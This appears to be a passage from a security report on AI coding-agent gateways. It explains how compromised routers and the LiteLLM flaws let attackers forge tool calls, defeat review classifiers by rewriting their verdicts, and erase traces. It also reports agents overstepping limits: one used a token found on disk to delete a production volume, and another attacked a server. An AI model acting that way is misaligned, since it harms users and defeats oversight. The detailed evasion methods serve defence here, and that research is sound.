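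*Approval* means that a person or a second model decides whether a tool call runs. Crane wants providers to require confirmation of destructive actions through a step the agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message. People who face too many such requests approve them out of habit, so approval works best for a few rare actions. Codex has an option in which a second model reviews calls that need elevated permissions and blocks the risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI says that in preliminary tests this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it examined.

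A *tool allowlist* specifies the tools or commands an agent may use and blocks all others. It is easy to set up and works well against unvetted tools, but it is less effective against harmful code that an approved tool runs. For example, any sensible allowlist would include `npm test`, but that command runs whatever test script the project defines.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway also made such deletions reversible by having its API keep deleted volumes for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. This makes the fifth premise much easier to satisfy, because someone who notices a wrong deletion the next morning can still undo it. It does not help with stolen data, because the theft can't be undone.

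### What an MCP gateway adds

Because an MCP gateway handles tool calls directly, it can apply several of these remedies in one place. It can hold the tool's credential so that the agent never has it, offer only approved tools, ask for approval before a risky call, and log the server's reply instead of the agent program's report of it.

Railway's own MCP server does this kind of brokering on the provider's side. The developer signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. The tokens are short-lived and are never stored in a file, and the agent can use only a fixed set of tools. If that set includes a tool that deletes things, the agent can still call it on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

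The larger weakness is that an agent with a shell can bypass the MCP gateway. Railway was already promoting its MCP server the day before the PocketOS deletion, but the agent used a token it found on disk to call Railway's ordinary API. A gateway controls access to a service only if the company also removes every other credential for that service from the agent's reach.

The gateway gives partial protection against malicious tools. If a tool runs on Maya's laptop, the gateway can inspect the arguments and the result but not what the code does to her files. If the company instead runs its tools in containers behind the gateway, her files aren't there for a malicious tool to read or change, though the tool still receives whatever the agent sends it. The gateway is also one more program that holds credentials, and a flaw in it could expose all of them at once.

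### Whether narrow permissions make agents useless

One objection to these restrictions is that an agent is valuable because it can do things nobody planned for. An agent that asks about each command saves the developer little time, and Fu and colleagues' strict policy blocked a lot of legitimate work as well as attacks. Restrictions may also provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. For example, the agent with the impossible spreadsheet task attacked a server because it had no internet access.

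The right remedy depends on whether the agent's task needs the permission. PocketOS could have used a narrower token without losing anything, because the agent was working in staging and the token was meant for managing domains. Access that no current task needs is common on developers' machines and can be removed with almost no downside. In the Terraform case, however, the agent could not move a live website to a new server without permission to change live infrastructure, so the better remedy is to review changes before they are executed. Terraform can list what it is about to create and destroy, and a person can read that list in a minute. Railway's dashboard similarly holds changes back until someone has had a chance to look at them.

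A company can also restrict where an agent acts instead of what it does. In a container that holds a copy of the project and no production credentials, the agent can run any command and at worst ruin the copy. This keeps most of the freedom that makes agents useful, but work on live systems still needs stricter controls.

The point about provocation is harder to answer. Better training may make agents less inclined to look for ways around a barrier, but a company can't count on that. It can give the agent an acceptable way to fail, for instance by telling it to stop and report when it lacks access. But the model can ignore such an instruction, as Crane found with his own project rules, so the barrier still has to hold when the agent tests it.

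## Model responses altered on the way back to the agent

Someone who controls the gateway can tamper with responses, sending Maya's agent a harmful tool call that the model never generated. In the earlier examples, the model generated the harmful call itself, perhaps because of a stranger's comment or a wrong guess, and the agent received it unchanged. With response tampering, the provider can send `npm test` and the agent can receive `npm test` plus a second command that uploads Maya's repository token. This would violate the first premise, that the gateway is honest and uncompromised.

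### What counts as an unaltered response

*Response integrity* means that the agent acts on exactly what the provider sent, apart from harmless changes in formatting. Gateways routinely make such changes when they reorder the fields of a tool call or join the pieces of a stream, which alters the bytes but not the command. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, compare only the parts of a response that determine what the agent does: the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the stated reason why the response ended. This comparison ignores reformatting but detects even a one-letter change to a command.

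The standard leaves out the text that people read. If a gateway changes the last sentence of the auth.ts task from "one test still fails" to "all tests pass", the agent's actions don't change, but Maya may merge broken code.

A gateway breaches response integrity if it deletes a dangerous command from a response and forwards the rest, even if the operator has good reasons. Withholding the whole response is not a breach, because the agent never acts on it.

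Response integrity also doesn't guarantee that the right request reached the right model. OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* describes a pipeline that may compress the conversation, run content checks, call tools on the server and retry with a fallback, none of which the response shows by default. If the pipeline compresses the conversation, the agent may receive an unaltered answer to a request that differs from the one it sent. A harmful command from a model that obeyed a hidden comment would also arrive unaltered.

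### Why encryption in transit does not help

Encryption protects the agent's connection to the gateway and the gateway's connection to the provider. But the gateway holds the response in plain text between the two, so it can change the response before encrypting it for the agent. The certificate check proves only that the agent has reached the gateway. Stricter checks, such as accepting only one particular certificate, make that proof stronger but don't show whether the gateway changed the response.

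An agent needs evidence in the response itself that a command came from the model, and today's responses contain none. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) built a research router that rewrites tool calls. They tested it with four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, sending 1,000 requests through each program for each type of attack. None of the programs checked where a call came from. The rewritten commands arrived in valid form every time, although a permission prompt or a sandbox might still have stopped them from running.

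Traffic may also pass through more than one intermediary. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, repeats an example from Liu and colleagues: a developer buys access from a reseller, who buys it from an aggregator, who uses OpenRouter, which contacts the company that runs the model. Each of them has the traffic in plain text, but the developer chose only the reseller. A company that rents its gateway from a supplier has good reason to ask where the supplier sends the traffic next.

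### Dishonest routers on the open market

Liu and colleagues also measured how often commodity routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid routers, mostly through Chinese marketplaces, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it on realistic tasks in a sandbox, and executed every tool call it returned while recording network connections and file changes. They counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled.

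One of the 28 paid routers and eight of the 400 free ones altered model responses. These rates are too close, and the counts too small, to show whether paying makes a developer safer. The researchers also let AWS credentials pass through the routers as bait, and someone later used those that had passed through 17 of the free routers. Another free router led to the theft of less than $50 in cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

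Two of the nine injecting routers hid their tampering. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other altered only sessions in autonomous mode on projects written in Rust or Go. A company that tested the first router on a dozen jobs like the auth.ts task would have sent 48 requests and seen nothing wrong. The second would never have altered Maya's project, which is written in another language. No test of limited length can rule out such triggers, so the count of nine is a minimum. The count of 17 is also a minimum, because a thief who stores a credential for later leaves no trace until using it.

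Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments on routers whose operators mean no harm. In the first, they leaked one of their OpenAI keys in chat groups and forums where router operators trade access. Strangers used it to process 100 million tokens, and the traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions. In the second, they set up relays with weak passwords or known flaws on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. These relays became part of other people's supply chains, whereas the GreyNoise decoys drew mostly probes. The relays handled about 2 billion tokens from 440 Codex sessions and exposed 99 credentials.

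The 440 sessions belonged to people who had never heard of the decoys. Someone upstream had found an open relay and begun sending customers' traffic through it. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the agent was in autonomous mode, so the researchers could have run commands on the user's machine by adding one line to a response. That percentage probably doesn't carry over to company developers, because these users were people who use cheap resold access.

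### What agents do with an altered response

Liu and colleagues' field study counts dishonest routers. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, take a dishonest router as given and measure what the agent then does. They define four levels of tampering, each harder to notice than the one before. Applied to the response that contains `npm test`, they work as follows:

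1. The router discards the response and sends only a harmful tool call.
2. It keeps `npm test` and the model's explanation, and adds the harmful call after them.
3. It adds the call and has a model rewrite the explanation, so that the call reads as a normal step of the task.
4. It generates the whole response afresh from two copies of the same model. One copy has only the task in its context, and the other also has an instruction to include the harmful call.

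At the fourth level, the router picks each token from a mixture of the two copies' probabilities:

*p* = *α* · *p*(injected) + (1 − *α*) · *p*(clean)

Fu and colleagues set *α* to 0.75. One process generates the whole text, so a reviewer has no boundary between original and added material to find. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so it is presumably harder to use with a provider that returns only finished text.

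They wrote 400 harmful tool calls by hand, 100 each for running malicious code, writing faulty code, stealing private data and compromising dependencies. They recorded agents working on three real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a public collection of programming tasks, then replayed the recorded responses and altered one at a randomly chosen point in the task. They ran each combination of harmful call and task once, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration.

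Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode denied none of the harmful calls at any permission level. This was almost inevitable in the most permissive settings, where the user has told the agent not to ask, but the agents also denied none in six stricter settings. One of these was Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent is supposed to read and propose changes but not make them. Fu and colleagues explain that plan mode enforces this restriction through the prompt. The prompt influences what the model writes, but the harmful call came from the router, and the agent program ran it.

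Others of the six programs have a second model review the call automatically. The program sends the review request to its model endpoint, which is the router. A router that has added a harmful command can recognise the request and return a verdict of "safe", and the program cannot check either the verdict or the command. The Codex reviewer that OpenAI recommended after the Hugging Face attack has the same weakness if its requests pass through the compromised gateway. In the one run that Fu and colleagues describe in detail, the agent downloaded and ran a remote script without any prior review.

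The tests measured automatic behaviour, so they left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves each call. The zero therefore doesn't apply to a developer who reads every command. It also comes from only three tasks and one set of handmade attacks, though more tasks would probably not have changed it much, because the agents had nothing to check a response against.

The developer may see little sign of the tampering. At the first level, Claude Code's task completion rate fell by about one percentage point with two of the four models tested and by about seven with the other two.

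Luo and colleagues studied an even less noticeable change, in which the router alters the code the agent writes. In the auth.ts task, the third response contains an edit to the login code. A router could replace it with one that passes all three tests but also lets in a user with an expired password. On bug reports from Django, a widely used web framework, such changes defeated a hidden security check in 69.0% of runs, compared with 10.5% of unaltered runs. The project's own tests passed in 51.7% of the altered runs, a somewhat lower rate than normal.

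Luo and colleagues describe these as security failures behind passing tests, but the share of runs that both passed the tests and failed the security check is unknown and could be anywhere from 21% to 52%. Their second collection, of short programming exercises, provides better evidence, because 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the tests also contained the planted weakness.

### Checks on the developer's machine

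A company can check each tool call on the laptop after it arrives from the gateway. Liu and colleagues tried three such defences on artificial examples.

The first is a *policy gate*, which blocks shell commands that download from unlisted sites or install unlisted packages. It stopped every attack in the main test and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. The second scores how unusual a tool call looks. With a false positive rate of 6.7%, it flagged 89.0% of plainly rewritten commands but only about half of those that swapped in a package with a similar name or waited for a trigger. The third is a log of what the agent received, which doesn't stop attacks but helps people investigate them afterwards.

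The policy gate failed every time the attacker knew about it. An attacker can bypass it by hosting the harmful file on a permitted site, or by planting a script first and running it later with a harmless-looking command.

Fu and colleagues' allowlist works in much the same way but denied only 31% to 44% of the harmful calls. The two results are compatible because the tests used different mixes of calls. The commands in the policy gate's main test all fetched something from an unlisted site or installed an unlisted package, which the gate checks for. Almost a third of Fu and colleagues' harmful calls created or edited files, and writing a weakness into a source file doesn't involve a site or a package.

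They also tested four models as separate reviewers:

| Level of tampering | Denied by the allowlist | Denied by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Response replaced | 34.9% | 49.9% to 64.4% |
| Call added | 44.1% | 40.3% to 51.1% |
| Call added, explanation rewritten | 31.1% | 41.5% to 51.8% |
| Response generated afresh | 30.8% | 39.1% to 50.8% |

These reviewers did better than the agents' own reviews because the test setup contacted them directly at the providers' addresses, so the router couldn't forge their verdicts. A company that copies this arrangement has to let its laptops reach a provider without going through the gateway, which weakens the second premise, that all model traffic passes through the gateway. File edits never triggered a review, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed the 12% of harmful calls that were edits.

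Small differences in the table mean little. The allowlist is a fixed rule and the 400 harmful calls were the same at every level, yet the share it denied varied by 13 points. Something else must have varied between the runs, but each combination was run only once, so the results don't show what it was.

Fu and colleagues also report a *wrong-block ratio*, the share of blocked calls that were harmless. It was 30% to 44% for the allowlist and 9% to 53% for the reviewers. This differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless calls that a check blocks. At the third level, one reviewer blocked 582 harmless calls and 513 harmful ones, for a wrong-block ratio of 53%. If the runs contained 12,000 harmless calls, its false positive rate was just under 5%.

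### How far this applies to a company's own gateway

Liu and colleagues excluded enterprise gateways from their sample, and Fu and colleagues assumed a hostile router, so neither study shows how often a company's own gateway alters commands.

A disgruntled administrator or an intruder could still do the same damage. In a company with 200 developers, control of the gateway would give that person access to 200 laptops at once. If the first premise fails, the company loses its view of the agents and, more seriously, the server it installed to stop harmful commands can be used to send them.

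### Responses signed by the provider

The most direct remedy is for the provider to sign its responses. Luo and colleagues built such a scheme, sign-c. A component in front of the model signs each response, and a small program on the developer's machine checks the signature before the agent sees any tool call. Email providers use a similar method, DKIM, to show that a message came from its stated domain.

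The component signs a short summary of each exchange:

*b* = (*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*)))

Here *s* identifies the session, *t* the turn within it, *q* the request and *c* the tool calls. The function κ removes anything that doesn't affect the agent's actions, such as formatting. *H* is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if its input does. If the gateway alters a command, the last fingerprint no longer matches. If it resends an old, genuine response, the turn is wrong. If it substitutes a genuine answer to another request, the request's fingerprint doesn't match. The gateway can't produce a new signature because it doesn't have the key.

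The gateway could instead delete the signature, so that the program on the laptop might mistake the response for one from a provider that doesn't sign. The program therefore needs a list of the providers that always sign, obtained in advance from a source the gateway can't influence, such as the program's own installation package. The gateway can then only forward the genuine response or withhold it, and Maya would notice if it were withheld.

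In tests on a popular open-source router, sign-c rejected every tampered response without rejecting any legitimate ones, and it increased response times by 0.0167%. A signature over the raw bytes would also have rejected legitimate responses, because routers reformat them.

The main obstacle to signing tool calls is that the provider has to take part. In their April 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues called for signatures but knew of no major provider that provided them. Signing also doesn't protect secrets, since the thieves who used the planted AWS credentials only had to read them in the requests. An agent that begins to act on a command while the response is still arriving would have to wait for the signature. A valid signature proves where a command came from but not that it is safe, so it does nothing against prompt injection.

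A big advantage of signing for a company is that the gateway can still read everything. Without the provider's key, it can log commands, look for dangerous ones and withhold a response, but it can no longer edit a response without invalidating the signature. Removing passwords from requests would presumably also make the signature check fail, since the signature covers the request.

### A relay that its operator cannot read

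*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes AEGIS, a remedy that needs nothing from the provider. It relies on an *enclave*, a region of a computer that the processor isolates so that even the machine's administrator can't read or change what runs there. The hardware can also issue an *attestation*, a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the exact program in the enclave.

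AEGIS puts only the part of the gateway that handles plaintext in an enclave, and leaves logins, provider keys and billing on the ordinary server around it. A helper program on Maya's laptop asks the enclave for an attestation. It checks the hardware maker's signature, compares the fingerprint with one the company has approved, and confirms that the attestation belongs to the current connection. It sends the request only if all three checks pass.

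The enclave swaps the gateway key for a provider key, sends the request to one of a fixed list of addresses, and passes the response back unchanged. The surrounding server receives the token counts, the status and the timing, but none of the text. Phala, which also offers an attested gateway, instead issues a signed receipt with the response for the client to verify. By the time the receipt arrives, the client has already sent its source code, whether or not it verifies the receipt correctly.

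A fingerprint is useful only if somebody has checked the program it identifies. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted code to 851 lines so that a customer, or the customer's coding agent, could review it. When they planted ten faults in the code, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. These results are encouraging, but the researchers wrote both the code and the faults, and carefully hidden faults are harder to find.

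AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues describe, including the theft of secrets. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, including 2.0 from the enclave itself. A coding agent's requests grow as it works, reaching 118,000 tokens, or roughly half a megabyte, by the end of a 50-request task. AEGIS added 52 milliseconds to a one-megabyte request. A model call takes about a second or more, so Maya would not notice the delay.

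Xie and colleagues state the limits of the guarantee. They assume an honest provider and model, and they exclude hardware attacks that infer an enclave's contents from its physical behaviour, though such attacks have broken enclaves before. The operator still chooses which of its provider accounts handles a request and can refuse service. It also sees the size and timing of the encrypted pieces, and earlier research has reconstructed parts of a streamed response from those alone.

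### A sealed relay cannot inspect traffic

AEGIS makes the first premise much easier to accept, but it removes the overall argument's reason for having a gateway. An organisation needs to read the commands to see and stop misuse, and a relay that hides them from the operator also hides them from the security team. Budgets would still work because the server receives token counts, but nobody could search the log for a poisoned README, scan requests for passwords, or hold back a command that deletes a database.

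One option is to inspect the traffic inside the enclave. Ordinary providers accept only readable requests, so some program along the way must already hold the plain text, and that program could also check it. Checking against an allowlist of sites and packages might take a few hundred more lines of code. To have a model review the traffic, the enclave could open its own connection to a provider on its fixed list. The surrounding server then couldn't forge the verdict, as an ordinary router could if the review passed through it.

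| Arrangement | Operator can read traffic | Operator can alter commands unnoticed | Gateway can inspect commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider signatures | Yes | No | Yes |
| AEGIS | No | No | No |
| Inspection in an enclave | Only what the inspector reports | No, if the code is sound | Yes |

Xie and colleagues deliberately kept such functions out. Counted the same way, AEGIS has 1,236 lines of code and the most similar open-source gateway that runs entirely in an enclave has 10,434. The larger program is harder to review and changes more often. Each change produces a new fingerprint that every laptop must be configured to accept, which makes it awkward to include detection rules that a security team may want to update weekly. The team could load the rules as signed data instead, but then whoever signs them decides what the inspector reports, and a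 rule that reports everything would expose the traffic as an ordinary gateway does.

If the inspector returns only "blocked", the security team can't investigate, but if it returns the command and its context, the operator can read them. The enclave could encrypt its reports with a key that the security team keeps away from the gateway's administrators. This seems a reasonable compromise for a company, which wants to protect its traffic from an intruder who has taken over the server, not from itself. The intruder would find only encrypted reports.

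Provider signatures would suit most companies better than any enclave, since they prevent unnoticed changes to responses while still allowing inspection. Until a provider offers signatures, a company that wants to read its agents' commands at an ordinary gateway has to trust whoever controls that gateway, so its security depends on how hard the gateway is to take over.

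## Compromise of the gateway itself

An intruder can take control of a gateway even if the company running it is honest. The best public record of this concerns LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that BerriAI maintains. During 2026, attackers twice inserted malicious code into its releases and exploited at least two flaws in running gateways, and researchers demonstrated several other ways to break in.

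### What an intruder gains

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026) lists what an attacker can reach after taking over a LiteLLM server. Provider keys in the configuration are in plain text. Those in the database are encrypted, but the secret that decrypts them is on the same server, so the encryption helps only against an attacker who has the database alone. If the gateway also brokers MCP connections, the attacker gets the credentials for those tools.

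The gateway's log may be more useful to an attacker than the keys because it contains source code and passwords. A software fault can add more secrets to it. LiteLLM (2026) reported in March that a fault in how it logged custom content checks could copy a request's headers, including the caller's key, into the spending log. Anyone who could read that log could then have used the key to pose as the developer.

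A company can replace a provider key in minutes, but it can't take back stolen code. Altered responses can also do lasting damage, because a forged command may leave a back door on Maya's laptop that remains after the company has cleaned the gateway.

### LiteLLM's record in 2026

| Problem | What the attacker needed | Fixed in | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in releases 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | A victim who installed one | 1.83.0 | Confirmed |
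| Database injection (CVE-2026-42208) | Probably only a network connection | 1.83.7 | Confirmed by CISA |
| Command injection (CVE-2026-42271) | Any valid gateway key | 1.83.7 | Confirmed by CISA |
| Login bypass (CVE-2026-48710) | A network connection, in some deployments | 1.84.0 | Likely |
| Obsidian's chain (CVE-2026-47101, -47102 and -40217) | An ordinary user account | 1.83.14 | Demonstration only |
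| Missing permission check (CVE-2026-35029) | Any valid account | 1.83.0 | Demonstration only |
| Redirection of the gateway's own requests (CVE-2026-59823) | Any valid gateway key | 1.83.9 | Demonstration only |
| Malicious code in release 1.107.0 | A victim who installed it | Withdrawn (1.106.2 is safe) | Confirmed |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers have used. The US vulnerability database, NVD, shows that CISA added the database injection on 8 May and set a deadline of 11 May to fix it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CISA added the command injection in June. A flaw that isn't in the catalogue may still have been used in attacks nobody reported.

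#### The March releases

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, attackers stole a credential from Trivy's build system in late February. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. Using credentials that still worked, they planted malicious code in Trivy, and that code let them publish LiteLLM releases.

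On 24 March the attackers uploaded two versions of litellm to PyPI, the public index developers use to install Python software. The first ran its malicious code when the gateway module loaded. The second, uploaded 13 minutes later, also ran it whenever any Python program started, so installing the package was enough to expose a machine (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). The code searched for more than 50 kinds of secret, including cloud credentials and model provider keys.

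A researcher discovered the compromise because a bug in the malicious code started so many processes that machines crashed. The researcher was testing a Cursor editor plugin that had installed LiteLLM in the background. Trend Micro thinks the theft could have continued for days or weeks without the bug.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Trend Micro says about three hours. A company should use the longer window that LiteLLM gives users for checking their installs, which runs until 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

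The official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the gateway, was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components. The most likely victims were therefore developers' machines and build servers that used LiteLLM as a library, and gateways that companies had installed themselves from PyPI. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. That indicates how far the theft spread, but a company whose domain appears in the archive didn't necessarily have a gateway.

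#### The flaws that attackers used

The first of the exploited flaws was in how LiteLLM checks gateway keys. It looks up each key in its database, and it had been putting the key's text directly into the query, so an attacker could send a "key" that contained database commands. The attacker presumably didn't need a valid key, since the commands ran during the check itself. According to OSV (2026), the flaw let attackers read the database and possibly change it, which could give them the credentials it held. The Hacker News reported that attackers were using the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure.

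The command injection was in LiteLLM's MCP features. Some MCP servers are programs that the gateway starts on its own machine, and LiteLLM had a function for testing a server before saving its configuration. The function ran the start command given in the user's request, so anyone who had or stole a gateway key could run commands on the gateway.

On its own, this function was "not exploitable by unauthenticated users", as LiteLLM told its users. But under certain conditions the login bypass let people without a key reach protected management functions, because LiteLLM trusted a header in which the caller names the server it wants. Microsoft (2026) examined a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway and concluded that the attacker had probably combined the two flaws. The attacker collected secrets from the running gateway, copied data from its database, took steps to keep access, and installed a cryptocurrency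 miner. A company that delayed its response because all its key holders were trusted employees would have misjudged the risk.

#### Check Point's two flaws

On 13 October, Check Point published details of two flaws that LiteLLM had already fixed in April. The first was that a function for changing the gateway's configuration didn't check whether the caller was an administrator. According to OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026), any logged-in user could use that function to read files on the server, take over other accounts or run code.

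The second flaw let a user with a valid key redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to another server. The same kind of redirection exposed Claude Code users' keys, but here it happens between the gateway and the provider, so it exposes the company's provider key instead of a single developer's credential.

Infosecurity Magazine gives 1.83.9 as the fixed version for both flaws, but Clubic lists a different version for each, and OSV confirms that the first was fixed in 1.83.0. The difference matters little in practice, since a company should by now be running a much newer version.

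#### The October release

After March, LiteLLM tightened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* mentions signed images and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. On 21 October, that process nevertheless built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's own analysis. On 27 May, someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an installation of LiteLLM's experimental agent platform. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used it to enter the platform and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The attacker then used that token to obtain the tokens of two engineers.

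Until the week of the attack, releases required approval from the account on the office laptop. The team then relaxed the rule so that any engineer could approve a release started by another. Requiring two people doesn't stop an attacker who has both of their credentials, and this attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

LiteLLM first suspected that the tokens came from an internal gateway's log, but replaced that explanation two days later. Some press reports still give the first explanation.

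The PyPI package was available for less than two hours, and the security firm Wiz cites about 49,000 downloads. Many of those were probably automated builds, so the number of victims is uncertain. Unlike in March, the attacker also poisoned the Docker images, including the one tagged "latest", so gateways set to fetch the newest image could have installed the malware automatically. The malware searched the gateway's database for stored provider credentials. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which models they gave access to, which suggests the attacker wanted to use or resell that access.

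Checking the signature would not have helped, since a signature shows that the release process produced a file, and here it had.

### From an ordinary account to a developer's laptop

Obsidian's demonstration starts with an ordinary account on the gateway and ends with a command running on a developer's machine.

The first flaw was in how LiteLLM created gateway keys. A user could attach to a new key a list of the functions it was allowed to call. The list was meant to restrict the key, but LiteLLM did not check it against the user's role and let the key call anything on it. An ordinary user could therefore create a key that could call the administrators' functions. One of these let users edit their own records, including the field that determines whether they are an administrator. Others let administrators upload small programs to check traffic, and those programs were restricted so weakly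 that they could run any command on the server.

The functions relied on the gateway to reject anyone without the right role, but the gateway's check was based on a list that the user wrote.

From there, Obsidian used a standard feature, the callback, which is code that the operator registers to run on every request and response. Claude Code was in a form of autonomous mode in which a classifier, rather than the developer, approves each tool call. The developer typed "hello", and the attack ran as follows:

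1. The gateway forwarded the request to the provider and received a genuine response.
2. The callback replaced that response with a forged tool call.
3. Claude Code asked the classifier whether the call was safe. That request also went through the gateway, and the callback rewrote it so that the call looked permitted.
4. Claude Code ran the command, which gave the researchers remote control of the developer's machine.
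5. The callback removed the traces of the forged call from the next request to the provider.

Fu and colleagues had already shown that a hostile router can forge a safety verdict. Obsidian did much the same from inside a company's own gateway, starting with the kind of account every developer has. Because of the attack's last step, even the provider's records would show an ordinary conversation, so investigators would have to find the command on the laptop.

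This attack has been demonstrated only once, but it would probably work again on a similar setup because it doesn't depend on manipulating the model that writes the code. According to The Hacker News, nobody has reported seeing the chain in a real attack.

Obsidian reported the flaws on 19 February and dates the complete fix to 25 April, 65 days later. For most of that time, a company that installed every update promptly was still exposed to at least part of the chain. By design, administrators can still register MCP servers that run as programs on the gateway, a feature Obsidian used to run commands on version 1.88.0. Anyone who steals a LiteLLM administrator's password can therefore take over the server without exploiting a flaw.

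### How far the record applies to other gateways

LiteLLM's record isn't enough to calculate how often gateways in general are compromised, or even how often LiteLLM is. That would require a count of installations, but the published figures count downloads. They range from almost 100,000 a month in Infosecurity Magazine to about 23 million a week in Help Net Security, and both figures include downloads by people who use LiteLLM only as a library.

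A long list of published flaws may also reflect close scrutiny. After the March attack, LiteLLM hired outside auditors and began paying for reports of flaws, and it learned of the database injection through that programme. A gateway with no published flaws may be safer, or nobody may have looked for them. Suppliers that run the gateway themselves can fix a flaw on their own servers before customers hear of it, as LiteLLM did with the login bypass on its cloud service.

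Other gateways probably have the same kinds of flaw as LiteLLM. Missing permission checks and injected commands are old problems in web software, and any gateway with user accounts, a database and an administration page can have them. Microsoft's report also describes an attack on RAGFlow, which answers questions from a company's documents. That attack is some evidence that attackers look for exposed AI servers generally, but it is not evidence that other gateways have LiteLLM's particular faults.

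### One gateway or 500 separate keys

The main argument against a gateway is that it puts everything worth stealing in one place. Without one, though, provider keys sit on hundreds of laptops, where the company can't guard them well.

The March attack supports the second view. The official gateway image was safe. The malicious code ran on machines that had the library installed, often without their owners' knowledge, and stole the keys it found there. A developer behind a gateway would have lost a gateway key instead of a provider key. The October attack supports the first view, because it infected gateways directly and searched them for provider keys.

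A company with 500 developers can either give each one a provider key with a personal limit or put them all behind one gateway.

| | 500 provider keys | 500 gateway keys and one gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Some keys leak almost every year | Gateway keys leak as often, and someone may also take over the gateway |
| Size of loss | One person's limit per leak | Less per leaked key, but a takeover exposes every provider key, the log and up to 500 laptops |
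| Revoking one key | Minutes, and one developer stops work | The same |
| Revoking everything | 500 keys on 500 machines | A few provider keys on one server, but all 500 developers stop, and their laptops need checking |

Let *p* be the chance that a given laptop leaks its key in a year, *L* the loss from a leaked provider key and *M* the smaller loss from a leaked gateway key. Let *q* be the yearly chance that someone takes over the gateway, and *G* the loss if they do. The gateway has the lower expected loss when

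*qG* < 500*p*(*L* − *M*)

With invented but plausible values of 2% for *p*, $5,000 for *L* and $500 for *M*, ten keys leak and the gateway saves $45,000 each year. If a takeover costs $2 million, the gateway is the better choice only when the chance of a takeover is below 2.25% a year, or about once in 44 years. If a takeover costs $500,000, the limit rises to 9% a year, or about once in 11 years.

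One compromise in 44 years seems optimistic for a gateway that is open to the internet and months behind on updates, but it may be realistic for a maintained gateway that can be reached only from the company's own network. Whether to concentrate the keys in a gateway therefore depends mainly on whether the company will maintain the server that holds them. A company with nobody to maintain it is probably better off with capped provider keys or a gateway run by a competent supplier.

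Expected loss also doesn't distinguish many small losses from one large one. Ten thefts of $5,000 are a nuisance, but a single theft that exposes all the company's code could threaten the business. And an attacker who controls the gateway can forge tool calls to send commands to developers' laptops, which a stolen provider key doesn't allow.

A gateway failure can also stop everyone's work without an attack. LiteLLM (2026) describes how a memory fault in version 1.100.0 caused two waves of crashes across one customer's gateway servers in September and thousands of failed requests.

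### Hardening the gateway

The flaws and attacks of 2026 suggest some fairly specific precautions. All of them use existing technology, and a company can test each one against a case where it would have made a difference.

#### Separate administration

Developers' agents need only the functions that relay model requests. A company can put a simple server in front of the gateway to pass those requests and reject everything else, while administrators connect by another route. Maya's key would then not have given access to the functions for testing MCP servers, editing user records or changing the configuration, even on an unpatched gateway. This setup wouldn't have stopped the database injection, because every model request goes through the key check. It also prevents developers from creating their own keys on the gateway, so somebody else has to issue them.

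Obsidian recommends treating LiteLLM's administrator role as equivalent to control of the machine it runs on. Few people should have the role, and administrators who also write code should use a separate account for coding.

#### An isolated host

The March malware tried to spread from the first infected machine. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, it used the credentials it found to install a back door on every machine in the cluster. An intruder can reach much less from a gateway that runs on its own host and has no credentials for the rest of the company's systems.

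Isolation can't protect the provider keys from an attacker who controls the gateway, because the gateway has to be able to use them. The company can limit what the attacker can do with them by creating separate keys for the gateway, with a spending cap at the provider and no access to stored files.

Switching off features that run code also helps. The command injection and Obsidian's chain both ended in features that start programs on the server, and a gateway that only relays model traffic doesn't need those features. A company that wants an MCP gateway can run it on a separate host, so that a flaw in one gateway doesn't expose the credentials in both.

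#### Restricted outbound traffic

A model gateway only needs to connect to a few providers, its database and perhaps a login service. A firewall that blocks every other destination would have stopped the March malware from sending stolen data to a domain that someone skimming a list of connections could easily have mistaken for one of LiteLLM's own. The same rule would have blocked the redirected requests in Check Point's second flaw.

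The rule doesn't prevent tampering, since forged commands reach the laptops inside ordinary responses. A careful thief could also upload data to their own account at a permitted provider.

#### Pinned releases

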